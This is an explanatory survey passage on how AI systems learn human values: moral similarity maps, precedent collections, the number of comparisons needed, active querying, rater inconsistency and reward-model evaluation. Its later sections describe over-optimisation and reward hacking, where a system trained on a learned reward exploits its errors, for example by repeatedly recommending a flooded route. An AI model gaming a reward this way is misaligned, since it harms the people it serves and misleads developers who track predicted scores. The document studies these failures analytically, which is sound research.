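The wording of the cases may also have helped to create the clusters. The autonomy principle mentions "independence, self-governance or freedom". One of the autonomy cases says that property owners felt a loss of all three, and the other describes limits on internet users' freedom. Shrader-Frechette had criticised Peterson's earlier experiments on similar grounds. The description of a case about greenhouse gases covered only sustainability, and left out that poor countries had caused the least warming but would suffer most from it.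 With those facts included, more people might have chosen fairness. Shea (2019) notes in a third review that, even with the short description, only 41 per cent of professional philosophers applied the sustainability principle to a climate case that Peterson considered a prototype for it.

Lokhorst also asks why there should be five principles, since four or six would divide the map just as well. Students in the survey chose "none of the principles" only 3 to 4 per cent of the time, but this can't settle the question because the researchers had selected the cases to suit the five principles.

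### From a principle to a decision

Two engineers who agree that the Challenger launch falls under the precautionary principle could still disagree about whether to delay it, because the principle requires "reasonable" measures and they may differ on what is reasonable. Shrader-Frechette points out that "unfair" and "significant" cause the same problem in other principles. The students chose principles but did not say what anyone should do, so the survey doesn't show whether people who agree on the principle also agree on the decision.

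A further difficulty is that applying the cost-benefit principle means adding up the benefits and costs to everyone affected, which requires something very like a utility function. Peterson's method avoids specifying one in advance, but a system would still need one whenever a case fell in that principle's region.

Principles can also conflict. Peterson holds that where their regions overlap, every option is somewhat right and somewhat wrong, and that a person may choose among the options at random as long as each principle has its due influence. Shrader-Frechette replies that a clash between an oil company's costs and fairness to poor countries does not make it somewhat wrong to halt climate change. Many philosophers would instead weigh the principles against each other. Verheyen and Peterson concede that their map does not describe this weighing, because similarity judgements reflect its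 result. Shea concludes that the weighing reappears in other forms, such as disputes about which prototype is closest.

Verheyen and Peterson do not claim that the map alone shows what is right. Using it that way requires another normative assumption, that people's similarity judgements are reasonably accurate. A more modest use needs only Aristotle's rule. If Maria considers two cases morally alike but applies different principles to them, a system could point this out and let her decide which judgement to change.

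A system could also learn from past outcomes instead of from the principles. *Case-Based Similarity for Social Robots*, by Skillicorn, Billingsley and colleagues, builds on the case-based decision theory of economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. Like the kernel methods in the last section, this theory weights known outcomes by similarity, so it still needs a number for how good each outcome was.

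### Comparing the structure of cases

Cases that look almost identical can call for opposite decisions. *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* (Blass and Forbus, 2015) discusses two scenarios in which a bomb in a restaurant will kill nine guests. In one, someone could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one person. In the other, someone could throw a guest onto the bomb. Each action would kill one person and save nine, but most people accept the first and reject the second. A map based on the details of the stories would place the two scenarios close together.

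Blass and Forbus therefore describe each case as a set of relations, such as who causes what, and match cases by these relations. In the patio scenario, the death is a side effect of saving the nine, whereas in the other it is the means of saving them. Their program also merges similar solved cases into generalisations, which keep what the cases have in common and give little weight to details such as whether the danger is a bomb or a trolley.

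They tested the program on eight dilemmas in four closely matched pairs like this one, counting the majority view in an earlier study as correct. The program tried each dilemma after learning from every possible subset of the other seven. The version that used only generalisations was always right when it had learned from all seven. With five or more solved cases, it did better than a version that retrieved individual cases and matched an exhaustive search of the solved cases.

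The program could give only a right answer or none, because it rejected any conclusion that contradicted its existing knowledge. The researchers had also written rules that recorded whether each death was a means or a side effect, and the solved cases came with a justification. The program learned to use this distinction without being given the principle behind it, but it did not have to discover the distinction.

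Choosing the relevant details is harder outside such puzzles, because the importance of one detail often depends on another. Skillicorn and colleagues give the example of a robot for which the weather matters outdoors but hardly matters indoors. If a learner compares cases A and B on one set of details and B and C on another, the two similarity scores may not be comparable. Skillicorn and colleagues conclude that similarity between cases can't simply be a metric on a list of features, and their system compares actions, places and properties separately.

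Similarities from off-the-shelf language models may also miss moral distinctions. In *Morality is Non-Binary* (2024), a model trained on moral labels placed texts from the same moral category closer together than an off-the-shelf model did.

### Collections of precedents

A system could instead look up what people decided in similar cases. *Case Repositories*, by Feng, Chen and colleagues, proposes collecting questions that people might ask a chatbot, together with judgements about whether it should answer in detail, give only general information, ask a follow-up question, refuse, or warn that the question breaks its rules. Because each case includes a judgement, a system would not have to interpret a principle to reach one.

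The researchers started with questions from online forums. In August 2023 they held six workshops in which 20 legal experts discussed which facts would change the appropriate answer. One question was from a company that makes mobile games and sells its users' data. The relevant facts included where the company operates, whether children play its games, and whether its advertisers also collect data. A language model then wrote versions of the question that varied one of these facts. In one version the advertisers collected no data, in another they collected it separately, and in a third they shared it with the company.

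Asking experts which facts matter partly answers Shrader-Frechette's question of the respects in which cases should be similar. It also produces pairs of cases that differ in only one respect, which could show where people's verdicts change. The last step, in which members of the public judge the answers and improve the cases, was only a proposal. The study therefore doesn't show whether people would agree on the verdicts, or whether a chatbot that followed the precedents would handle new questions well.

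### Distances between moral outlooks

A system can also measure the distance between whole sets of preferences. A simple distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they put in opposite orders. If Maria ranks cycling first, the bus second and walking third, and an environmental guideline differs only in ranking walking above the bus, they disagree about one pair out of three. A system could follow Maria's ranking when it is close enough to the guideline, and otherwise look for a compromise.

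Computer scientists have developed this idea for CP-nets, which represent conditional preferences such as "if it is raining, I prefer the bus to the bicycle, other things being equal". Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 possible situations and more than half a million pairs, so they trained a neural network to estimate the distance instead of checking every pair. The method needs no utility function, but someone has to supply the ethical ranking. A plain count of disagreements also gives a disagreement about tea and coffee the same weight as one about helping and harming.

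*Social choice using moral metrics* (Halpern, 2021) takes the size of a disagreement into account. Halpern describes a person's moral system by the probability of each response to each situation, then calculates the distance between two people's moral systems from a distance between responses and a weight for each situation.

Suppose three judges sentence shoplifters and burglars, and the distance between two sentences is the difference in months.

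| Judge | Shoplifting | Burglary | Distance from A, weighted by frequency | Distance from A, weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 months | 24 months | – | – |
| B | 2 months | 12 months | 4.0 | 7 |
| C | 6 months | 24 months | 4.8 | 3 |

If 80 per cent of cases are shoplifting, judge B is closer to A than C is, but if both crimes count equally, C is closer. Anyone who uses such a distance therefore has to decide whether to give more weight to common situations or important ones.

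Halpern suggests using these distances to check whether an election offers voters a real choice, for instance by requiring that 80 per cent of them have a candidate reasonably close to their own views. The same calculation can compare the moral system a person professes with the one their behaviour shows, and Halpern calls the distance between the two a hypocrisy. A learner could use the distances between people to decide whose judgements are the best guide to Maria's when she has given few of her own. Halpern has not measured any of these distances. Measuring them would require enough responses from each person to estimate how they usually react to each kind of situation.

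## How many judgements are needed, and of what kind

Comparing two people's moral systems requires estimates of how often each person responds in each way, and even one such estimate takes many answers. Suppose 60 per cent of passengers prefer the express bus to the stopping bus. If the company asks n randomly chosen passengers, the 95 per cent margin of error in its estimate is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / n)

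which falls to five percentage points when n is about 370. If the company only wants to know which bus most passengers prefer, about 65 answers will usually be enough, as the majority among them will be right 95 per cent of the time.

A strong preference takes few answers to detect but many to measure precisely. A 60 to 40 split gives a Bradley-Terry gap of 0.41, and 370 answers are enough to estimate it to within about 0.21. A 99 to 1 split gives a gap of 4.6, but estimating it with the same precision takes about 9,000 answers. It takes more because the estimate depends on how rare the minority answer is, and that answer appears only once in every 100.

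A thousand situations form 499,500 pairs. Collecting 370 answers for each pair would require about 185 million answers. Any practical method therefore has to infer most comparisons from others, which requires assumptions.

### What each assumption saves

| Assumption | Comparisons for 1,000 situations |
|---|---|
| Answers are noisy and every pair is separate | 185 million |
| Answers contain no errors | 499,500 |
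| Preferences are also transitive | about 10,000 |
| Preferences also follow distance from an ideal point in ten known dimensions | a few hundred, if well chosen |

If Maria's preferences are transitive and she makes no errors, she can rank the situations by inserting them into a list one at a time. She compares each new situation with the one in the middle of the list, then with the one in the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on. The thousandth situation takes about ten comparisons, and ranking n situations takes about n log₂ n in total.

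Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, also assume that each situation has a known position in a space and that she prefers whichever is closer to her ideal point. Suppose the only feature is the length of a journey. If she prefers 10 minutes to 20, her ideal length is below 15 minutes, so she must also prefer 20 minutes to 60. Their algorithm takes the situations in random order and has her compare two only when her earlier answers don't determine which she prefers. To rank n situations in d dimensions, it needs, on average, a constant multiple of d log n comparisons. Their formula for the number of possible rankings implies that any method needs at least about 170 comparisons to reliably find the ranking in this example.

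Most of this saving depends on choosing the questions well. In ten dimensions, at least ten particular comparisons separate each ranking from its neighbours, and the ranking can't be determined if any one of them is missing. If the company picks pairs at random, it has to ask about 93 per cent of all pairs to have a 50 per cent chance of including all ten. A learner that can tolerate a few wrongly ordered pairs needs far fewer comparisons.

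Errors raise the cost again, especially when situations are nearly tied. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* gives the number of randomly chosen comparisons needed to find the best k of n items. Up to a constant, *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) puts it at

n log n / (τ(k) − τ(k+1))²

where τ(k) is the share of its comparisons that the k-th best item wins. If the tenth-best of 1,000 situations wins 95 per cent and the eleventh 94 per cent, this comes to about 70 million. A learner that chooses its questions can do much better, because it can soon stop asking about situations that are clearly in or out of the top ten.

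### Accuracy depends on what people compare

Reward models infer the value of new answers from features they share with old ones. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and people choose exactly by the Bradley-Terry formula. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted weights satisfy

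average squared error in the gaps ≤ C × (d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n)

where n is the number of comparisons and C is a constant. Twice as many features therefore require about twice as many comparisons, and halving the typical error requires four times as many. The number γ is p(1 − p) for a gap about as large as the model allows. Allowing gaps of up to 5 instead of only tiny ones makes the bound about 1,400 times larger.

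The average on the left covers only the pairs that people compared. Zhu and colleagues give an example with four options that shows how badly a learner can do elsewhere. In Maria's terms, a busy road costs her 1 and a view of the river is worth 0.1:

| Route | True value |
|---|---|
| Busy road with a view | −0.9 |
| Busy road without a view | −1 |
| Quiet road without a view | 0 |
| Quiet road with a view | 0.1 |

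Suppose the learner asks her a million times to compare the two busy roads, and only once to compare a busy road with a quiet one, neither with a view. It will estimate the value of the view almost perfectly. But there is a 27 per cent chance that she picks the busy road over the quiet one. If she does, the learner will conclude that she likes traffic and recommend the worst kind of road, however many more times it asks about the view. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss in their example never falls below 0.1.

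Zhu and colleagues recommend pessimism, which means scoring each option by the lowest value that is reasonably consistent with the data. If the learner measures values relative to the quiet road without a view, it has good evidence that a view adds value and almost none that traffic does, so it picks the quiet road with a view. Pessimism has an error bound that shrinks with more data, provided that the comparisons cover the difference between the best option and the reference option. This makes the choice of reference important. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest the most common option in the data, which here is a busy road. Relative to that road, the learner has almost no evidence about either quiet road, so the error is no longer guaranteed to shrink, and the learner could keep choosing busy roads for Maria. The penalty that keeps a chatbot close to its starting model is a similar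 kind of caution.

Zhu and colleagues also consider judges who rank several answers at once. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons, and developers have often trained on the six as if they were separate. They prove that this works, but that fitting the ranking as a whole is more efficient when there is a lot of data.

### Rates for demonstrations

For demonstrations, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the reward weights shrinks in proportion to d/n, where n is now the number of recorded journeys. Their measure counts errors more heavily in directions that affect behaviour more. The result holds when rewards are weighted sums of features, the person follows the softmax rule, each action has only one possible outcome, and the data determine every weight. Under these conditions, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

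The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's journeys and the predicted ones shrinks at the same rate. With ten times as many journeys, it falls to a tenth, whereas earlier results guaranteed only a fall to about a third. If the person doesn't follow the softmax rule, the estimate still converges at this rate, but to the rewards whose predictions best fit the behaviour, which may not be the person's actual rewards.

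Someone who only wants to compare policies in the same environment does not need to identify the rewards. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that the logarithm of each action's observed probability can stand in for its reward. If Maria cycles 73 per cent of the time and otherwise takes the bus, the stand-in rewards are −0.31 and −1.31. They differ by 1, as the true rewards do under the softmax rule. The method gives confidence intervals for differences between policies even when a flexible machine-learning model estimates the probabilities. However, it requires a known discount rate, and every action must have some minimum probability in every state; a route that Maria never takes, for example, has no finite stand-in reward.

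### Recovering a preference without a formula for errors

The bounds so far assume a particular formula for how people choose. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, assume only that the person is more likely to choose the option they prefer from every pair. The learner picks the preference that contradicts the fewest choices. As the number of randomly drawn pairs grows, this estimate approaches the person's preference, as long as the pairs can come from anywhere in the space of options.

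Learning from a finite number of answers also requires restricting the set of candidate preferences. Suppose someone prefers larger numbers between 0 and 1, and every question uses numbers above 0. Any finite list of their answers would also fit a preference that ranks 0 as high as 1, provided the value it assigns drops steeply enough just above 0. Limiting how sharply values can change rules this out. Candidate preferences also can't have broad regions of indifference, because choices within those regions would provide no information.

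Weaker assumptions give a much weaker guarantee. For gambles over three prizes, with errors that become steadily rarer as the gap in utility grows, the bound on the number of choices needed rises with the 20th power of the desired accuracy. Halving the error would take about a million times as many choices. This is surely pessimistic, since the relative utilities of three prizes amount to little more than one unknown number. But it shows how much other methods reduce the number of choices needed by assuming a formula.

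### Choosing the next question

Active querying reduces the number of questions by choosing each one in light of the previous answers. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Start with a probability distribution over possible reward functions.
2. For each candidate question, calculate how much the answer would be expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward function.
3. Ask the question with the largest expected reduction.
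4. Update the distribution with the answer, and repeat.

The quantity in step 2 is the information gain:

uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the rewards were known

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose the learner considers it equally likely that Maria doesn't mind traffic or that each stretch of main road lowers a route's value to her by 1.39. Asking her to compare one stretch of main road with the canal gives the learner 0.07 bits, because she would choose the canal with a probability of 50 per cent under the first hypothesis and 80 per cent under the second. With three stretches of main road, the second probability rises to 98 per cent and the gain to 0.27 bits. A choice between two canal routes that are equally good under both hypotheses gives the learner no information, although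 its answer is the hardest to predict. The best questions are therefore those whose answers have different probabilities under the two hypotheses.

The starting distribution matters most when the learner asks few questions. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee, taking care to avoid a laptop but paying little attention to how close the mug gets to someone nearby. A learner that treats the whole demonstration as reliable will start with a wrong belief about that distance and use its first questions to correct it. The robot in the paper keeps what it learned about the laptop, makes no initial assumption about the distance to the person, and assumes that an apple on the table is irrelevant. It then tells the user which features to focus on when answering.

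In simulation, the new starting distribution did up to 30.8 per cent better than standard active querying with few questions. In a user study, both the starting distribution and the explanations significantly improved the learned rewards, and they worked better together. The method depends on a language model to judge which features are irrelevant, so a mistake could make a feature that matters harder to learn. It also assumes that people told to focus on some features will ignore the rest.

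Finding good behaviour often doesn't require precise knowledge of bad options. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares clips that have both high predicted reward and high uncertainty. On simulated robot-arm tasks, the system learned from fewer interactions on average than the alternatives, though the answers came from a program that knew the true reward. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a bound on the number of questions that adapts to the difficulty of the problem, and reports consistent improvements in the accuracy of reward models.

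### When choosing does not help

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Random Is Hard to Beat* that active selection gave language models almost no advantage over random pairs. They trained four models, with up to seven billion parameters, on comparisons between answers that the models had just written. Random pairs sometimes worked better, and selection made each cycle of questions and training take about 20 times as long. Selection did help one of the weaker models, for which some training runs collapsed with random pairs. With one judge, that model's accuracy on standard tests fell by an average of 12 points with random pairs, compared with 0.4 points with selected pairs.

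Oh and colleagues suggest that the models have already learned so much, and produce such varied answers, that a random sample is informative enough. But they tested only one selection rule, which favours prompts where the model's answers are unpredictable and then picks the pairs with the largest difference in the model's implicit scores. The model already predicts with confidence which answer in those pairs is better, so the experiment doesn't show that choosing pairs by information gain would also fail.

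Active querying also can't solve the problem if none of the candidate functions fits. Suppose Maria likes walks of about 20 minutes and dislikes shorter or longer ones. A learner that can only multiply the length by a weight has to conclude that longer walks are either always better or always worse. Better questions may lead it to the best available weight sooner, but that weight will still get many comparisons wrong. In simulations for *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a linear reward model stopped improving while it still mispredicted more than 10 per cent of preferences. A more flexible model kept improving with the same method of choosing questions. When the reward model could fit the preferences, noisier answers raised the number of questions needed but also increased the relative advantage of choosing them well.

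### What the records should contain

*Data for IRL* instead lists requirements for the kind of data a learner needs. Some of these requirements have more support than others.

| Requirement | Support in the essay |
|---|---|
| Records long enough to show the goal | Examples and experiments |
| Records that include the relevant features | Examples and experiments |
| Data from varied contexts | Informal argument |
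| Fresh data | Informal argument |
| Data from many different people | Informal argument and a simplified proof |

Long records of behaviour matter because a short one can fit many different goals. In one of the essay's examples, a short stretch of a path could lead to a reward in any of six places. A longer record can also show why someone's behaviour changed. If it shows a person taking a drug and then becoming aggressive, a learner can avoid attributing the aggression to the person's usual values. But some kinds of evidence can be shorter. Comparisons of clips lasting one or two seconds were enough to teach simulated robots in 2017, because the viewers already knew the goal.

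The argument for varied contexts combines two different problems. If Maria's values stay the same but her circumstances change, identifiability theorems show that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify her values. If her values themselves depend on the context, data from one context may reveal little about another. The essay gives the example of freedom, which matters in a debate about Covid-19 measures but hardly at all in one about nuclear disarmament. It concludes that a learner would have to observe every context to learn all of a person's values, but this is true only if contexts have nothing in common that the learner could use to generalise.

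Discarding old answers leaves fewer to learn from, a drawback the essay doesn't discuss. Suppose Maria compares cycling with the bus 30 times a month, and the gap in value between them, now about 1, drifts by 0.1 a month. Using only the latest month gives a typical error of 0.41, mostly from noise. Using the latest three months reduces the error to 0.28, but using a whole year raises it to 0.61, because the average answer is six months old. The best cut-off depends on how fast her values change, and a learner needs some old data to estimate that rate.

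The simplified proof concerns decisions for a whole population. As the number of observed people grows, the best actions for them approach the best actions for everyone, provided the sample is representative. If passengers are evenly divided but those who prefer the express are twice as likely to answer a survey, about 67 per cent of replies will favour it even with a million replies, and a random sample of 370 would give a more accurate estimate.

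The number of people can also matter more than the number of answers. If 37 passengers each answer ten similar questions, and any two answers from the same passenger have a correlation of 0.3, the 370 answers are only as informative as about 100 independent ones for estimating what passengers in general prefer. For learning Maria's own values, other people's answers help only to the extent that those people share something with her, such as a similarity metric.

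A commenter on the essay objected that the requirements are not equally important. The commenter thought context dependence seemed solvable, but not people's poor planning and mistaken beliefs. This seems right, because even with longer, more recent and more varied records of biased choices, we would still need a normative assumption to separate people's values from their mistakes.

### What different judgements are worth

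The number of possible responses limits how much information one judgement can contain.

| Judgement | Most information | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two options | 1 bit | Reveals little about strength |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 2.3 bits | People use the scale differently |
| Ranking of four options | 4.6 bits | Takes more effort |
| Demonstration of one route out of 1,000 | 10 bits | The person must know the alternatives and be able to carry out the task |
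| Choice made by an AI judge | 1 bit | Reveals the judge's preference, not a person's |

Real judgements usually contain much less than this. Maria's choice of route, for example, provided only 0.07 bits. Most of the information in a demonstration may also be about things the learner already knows, such as that Maria wants to get home.

In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert argues that people can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one, so developers can collect comparisons on tasks that people cannot demonstrate. Developers also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from users, show them two answers side by side, or ask them to pick one of several pictures. This feedback is easy to collect as people use a product, but each interface influences the preference it records. According to Lambert, pairs that a program creates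 and labels can work better than judgements of quality in narrow fields with clear rules, such as mathematics.

AI judges can supply large numbers of comparisons without a person reading each pair. Their usefulness depends on the kind of errors they make. Suppose a judge reports a random passenger's preference correctly 80 per cent of the time and reverses it otherwise. A 60 to 40 preference for the express then appears as 56 to 44 in the labels, and finding the majority takes about 185 labels instead of 65. If each label costs a tenth as much as a passenger's answer, using the judge is still cheaper. But if the judge consistently favours longer responses, more labels will only make the learner reproduce that bias more precisely.

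Oh and colleagues' experiments show how a weak judge can mislead developers. In some runs with DeBERTa, a small judge, the trained model beat its starting version in more than 90 per cent of the judge's comparisons, but the model's accuracy on standard tests fell by more than 10 points. Accuracy generally fell less with stronger judges. The tests measured general ability, so they don't show how closely any judge matched people's preferences.

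### Data sets in use

The preference data sets described in earlier sections range from 700 comparisons for a robotics task to more than 230,000 in Community Alignment, but none has close to 370 judgements per pair. Where ten people judged the same answers, as in parts of Community Alignment, the margin of error on a 60 to 40 split is about 30 percentage points, and with MultiPref's four judges it is about 48. Reward models can learn from such data because the same features appear in many pairs, so errors about individual pairs partly cancel out.

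This affects how a developer should spend a fixed budget. If a judgement costs $5, a $500,000 contract buys 100,000 of them. The developer could measure how people split on about 270 pairs, to within five percentage points, or get one judgement on each of 100,000 pairs. In Zhu and colleagues' bound, ten judgements of one pair count the same as one judgement each of ten pairs that differ in the same features. New pairs can also cover other features, so they are usually better for fitting a single reward function. But one judgement per pair can't show whether people disagree about that pair, so a developer who wants to measure disagreement has to pay for repeated judgements.

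## How to tell whether a learned value function is right

A learned value function can only be tested indirectly, because nobody can look up how much a person truly values something and compare it with the estimate. There are four main kinds of test, and each can miss some errors.

| Test | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| The function predicts judgements that the developer kept out of the fitting | Errors the person makes every time, and situations that the test leaves out |
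| The method recovers a known function in a simulation | Differences between real and simulated people |
| A system that optimises the function behaves well | Mistakes that have no effect until conditions change |
| The person endorses the function on reflection | Consequences the person didn't see, and the effect of a persuasive explanation |

If Maria never notices the ferry, a function that undervalues it will still predict her choices perfectly. A simulation can reveal this kind of error, because the researcher writes down a value function, generates answers from it, and measures exactly how far the estimate is from the original. But the researcher also picks the choice model that generates the answers, so success shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold, which doesn't establish that the function fitted to Maria is right.

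Training a system on the learned function and watching what it does can be misleading, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. The system may behave badly because the training failed, even if the function is right, and it may behave well even if the function is wrong. Suppose Maria prefers the canal to the park and the park to the main road, but the learned function ranks the main road above the park. The system will correctly send her along the canal until the canal path closes, and then it will send her along the main road instead of through the park.

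### The ceiling set by unreliable answers

A function that predicts 86 per cent of Maria's answers could be mediocre or perfect, depending on how consistent she is. Suppose that she gives her usual answer to a question with probability p. No model can predict more than a share p of her answers, because it can't do better than always predicting the usual one. We can estimate p by asking the questions twice. If her errors are independent, her two answers agree with probability

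a = p² + (1 − p)²

which is 76 per cent at p = 0.86. So if her answers agree 76 per cent of the time, the ceiling is 86 per cent, provided that all the questions are equally hard for her. If they are not, the ceiling is lower. It would be only 76 per cent if she were certain about 52 per cent of the questions and guessed the rest.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, which analysed 52 people, six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, in varying order. People gave their own usual answer more than 99 per cent of the time on the three pairs where almost everyone agreed, and 86 to 88 per cent of the time on the three controversial pairs. Only five people were perfectly consistent. These figures slightly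 overstate consistency because the "usual" answer is whichever one the person gave more often, so someone who answered by tossing a coin 20 times would score about 59 per cent on average.

Rushing doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. On the controversial pairs, they took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones. They were also less consistent when their fitted values for the two patients were close, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

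Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two logistic models of the same person made the same prediction for 83 per cent of pairs on average. Much of the disagreement probably came from fitting each model to about 60 answers, rather than from people changing their minds. When the answers came from a simulated person who followed fixed rules without error, the models' predictions still matched for only 89 per cent of pairs.

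*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) was a larger study of 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answers to repeated questions 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the question. Models fitted to each person had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the people whose answers and models both varied most than for the most stable people. The least stable people's models also tended to become less accurate as they answered more questions after training. Purely random errors would have kept the error rate constant, so some of these people had probably changed how they decided.

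People who rate chatbots can be even less consistent. In *PRISM*, one participant rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* also examines PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. One person rated one version of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor at 100 and another version at 0.

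These errors did not cancel out. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. The scale could explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores, since someone who rates most requests near 100 has little room to vary. It is still unknown whether filtering out inconsistent raters produces better reward models.

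Repeating questions also helps check the raters. According to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), comparing a rater's two answers to the same question often gives a better estimate of the rater's quality than comparing the answers with an expert's. Developers can make their results look better by dropping the hard questions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. Their slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on strong preferences, which gives a clearer test but leaves out the close calls.

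### Asking the person to reconsider

Someone who answers the same question differently on Monday and Friday may have been careless or may have reconsidered. Keswani and colleagues found that their more consistent participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, which may have been because they were getting tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. A developer would want to ignore changes caused by carelessness or fatigue and follow those that came from reflection, but can't tell them apart from the choices alone.

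Asking people whether they stand by a choice could help, but a quick check doesn't ensure that they reflect on it. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, people had to confirm each decision in a window. They changed fewer than 2 per cent of their choices, even for the controversial pairs, where 12 to 14 per cent of their answers differed from the one they usually gave.

A better test would show Maria her conflicting answers and what the function recommends in cases where those answers matter, then give her time to decide which she endorses. But she can review only a few dozen recommendations, not the scores a neural network would give to every possible situation. She might also accept a recommendation because the explanation is persuasive, which was a concern with the stories in the moral graph study. Treating her considered verdict as more authoritative than her first is another normative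 assumption.

### Low error and high regret

Even if Maria is consistent and the function predicts nearly all her judgements, a program that follows it could give her terrible advice. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a paper by Fluri and colleagues, is subtitled "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret", and a small example shows why.

Maria can choose among 500 routes across her city. One route floods and has a true value of −10, while the true values of the other 499 are spread evenly between 0 and 5. The learned function is correct for those 499 but gives the flooded route a score of 6. Its average error is 16/500, or about 0.03. It also puts 99.6 per cent of all pairs in the right order, because only pairs that include the flooded route are in the wrong order. A test on 200 random pairs has a 45 per cent chance of missing that route. But a program that recommends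 the route with the highest score will send Maria along the flooded one every time. Her regret is 5 − (−10) = 15, the largest possible.

An average test error of ε allows an error as large as ε/q in situations that make up a share q of the test. A low enough average error would guarantee low regret, but the threshold depends on the rarest situation the system could choose. A random test gives every option equal weight, whereas an optimiser searches for the options with the highest scores, including any scored too high by mistake.

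A learned value function can also have a large error and no regret. If it added 100 to the true value of every route, its average error would be 100, but its regret would be zero because the best route would still rank first.

### Over-optimisation

Developers usually use the penalty β, from the section on comparisons, to limit how far a system can move from its starting behaviour. Suppose the program starts by suggesting all 500 routes equally often, and the developer then tunes it to the learned function. A smaller β lets the program move further from suggesting them equally.

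| Tuning | Chance of suggesting the flooded path | Average predicted value | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| β = 1 | 2.7% | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| β = 0.5 | 13% | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| β = 0.1 | nearly 100% | 6.0 | −10.0 |

Some tuning helps, because the learned value function is right about most routes. With more tuning, the predicted value keeps rising while the true value falls. This is over-optimisation, and a developer who watched only the predicted value would not notice it.

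In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the same pattern in language models. They let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for people's true preferences, trained "proxy" reward models on its choices, and optimised answers for the proxy. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold score first rose with the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, then levelled off or fell. Larger proxies led to higher gold scores. The size of the optimised model made little difference, but *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes.

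Gao and colleagues found no clear law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their model, the true scores of possible answers follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers suits any given prompt. With M comparisons, they prove that

gain in true score ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

When K exceeds ln M, allowing more optimisation does not raise the limit on the gain, and more data raises it only slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 360,000 doubles ln M but increases √(ln M) by only 41 per cent. Doubling the data justifies raising K by about 0.7.

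To test this, they generated up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained much smaller proxies on them. The peak gold score grew roughly as the formula predicts, even when simulated noise reversed a third of the labels. The smallest proxy's results fitted ln M about as well as √(ln M), so the results support very slow growth more clearly than the exact formula. The gold model was also a neural network rather than a person, and the researchers only selected or reweighted answers that a language model had already written, without training it further.

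Retraining the reward model on new judgements of the tuned model's answers slows over-optimisation, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gains shrink with each round. Another approach is to train several reward models and be wary of answers on which they disagree. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes this as a practical way to account for uncertainty. The approach won't catch a mistake that all the models make.

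### Distances between reward functions

When researchers know the true reward function, they can compare the learned one with it directly. Subtracting one from the other is a poor method, because potential shaping can make equivalent functions differ by large amounts. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* explains that two functions can also be numerically close yet rank all policies in opposite orders.

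Gleave and colleagues' EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) ignores potential shaping and the scale of the rewards. It first replaces each reward with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where A is a random action and S and S′ are random states. If shaping has added a potential to the reward for reaching s′, the second term removes it, and the third does the same for the potential of s. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the adjusted rewards of the two functions over many transitions:

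distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance ranges from 0, when the correlation is 1, to 1, when the correlation is −1. If the transitions include every possible combination of state, action and next state, a distance of 0 means the two functions differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor. Two such functions have the same optimal policies in any environment with those states, actions and discount rate.

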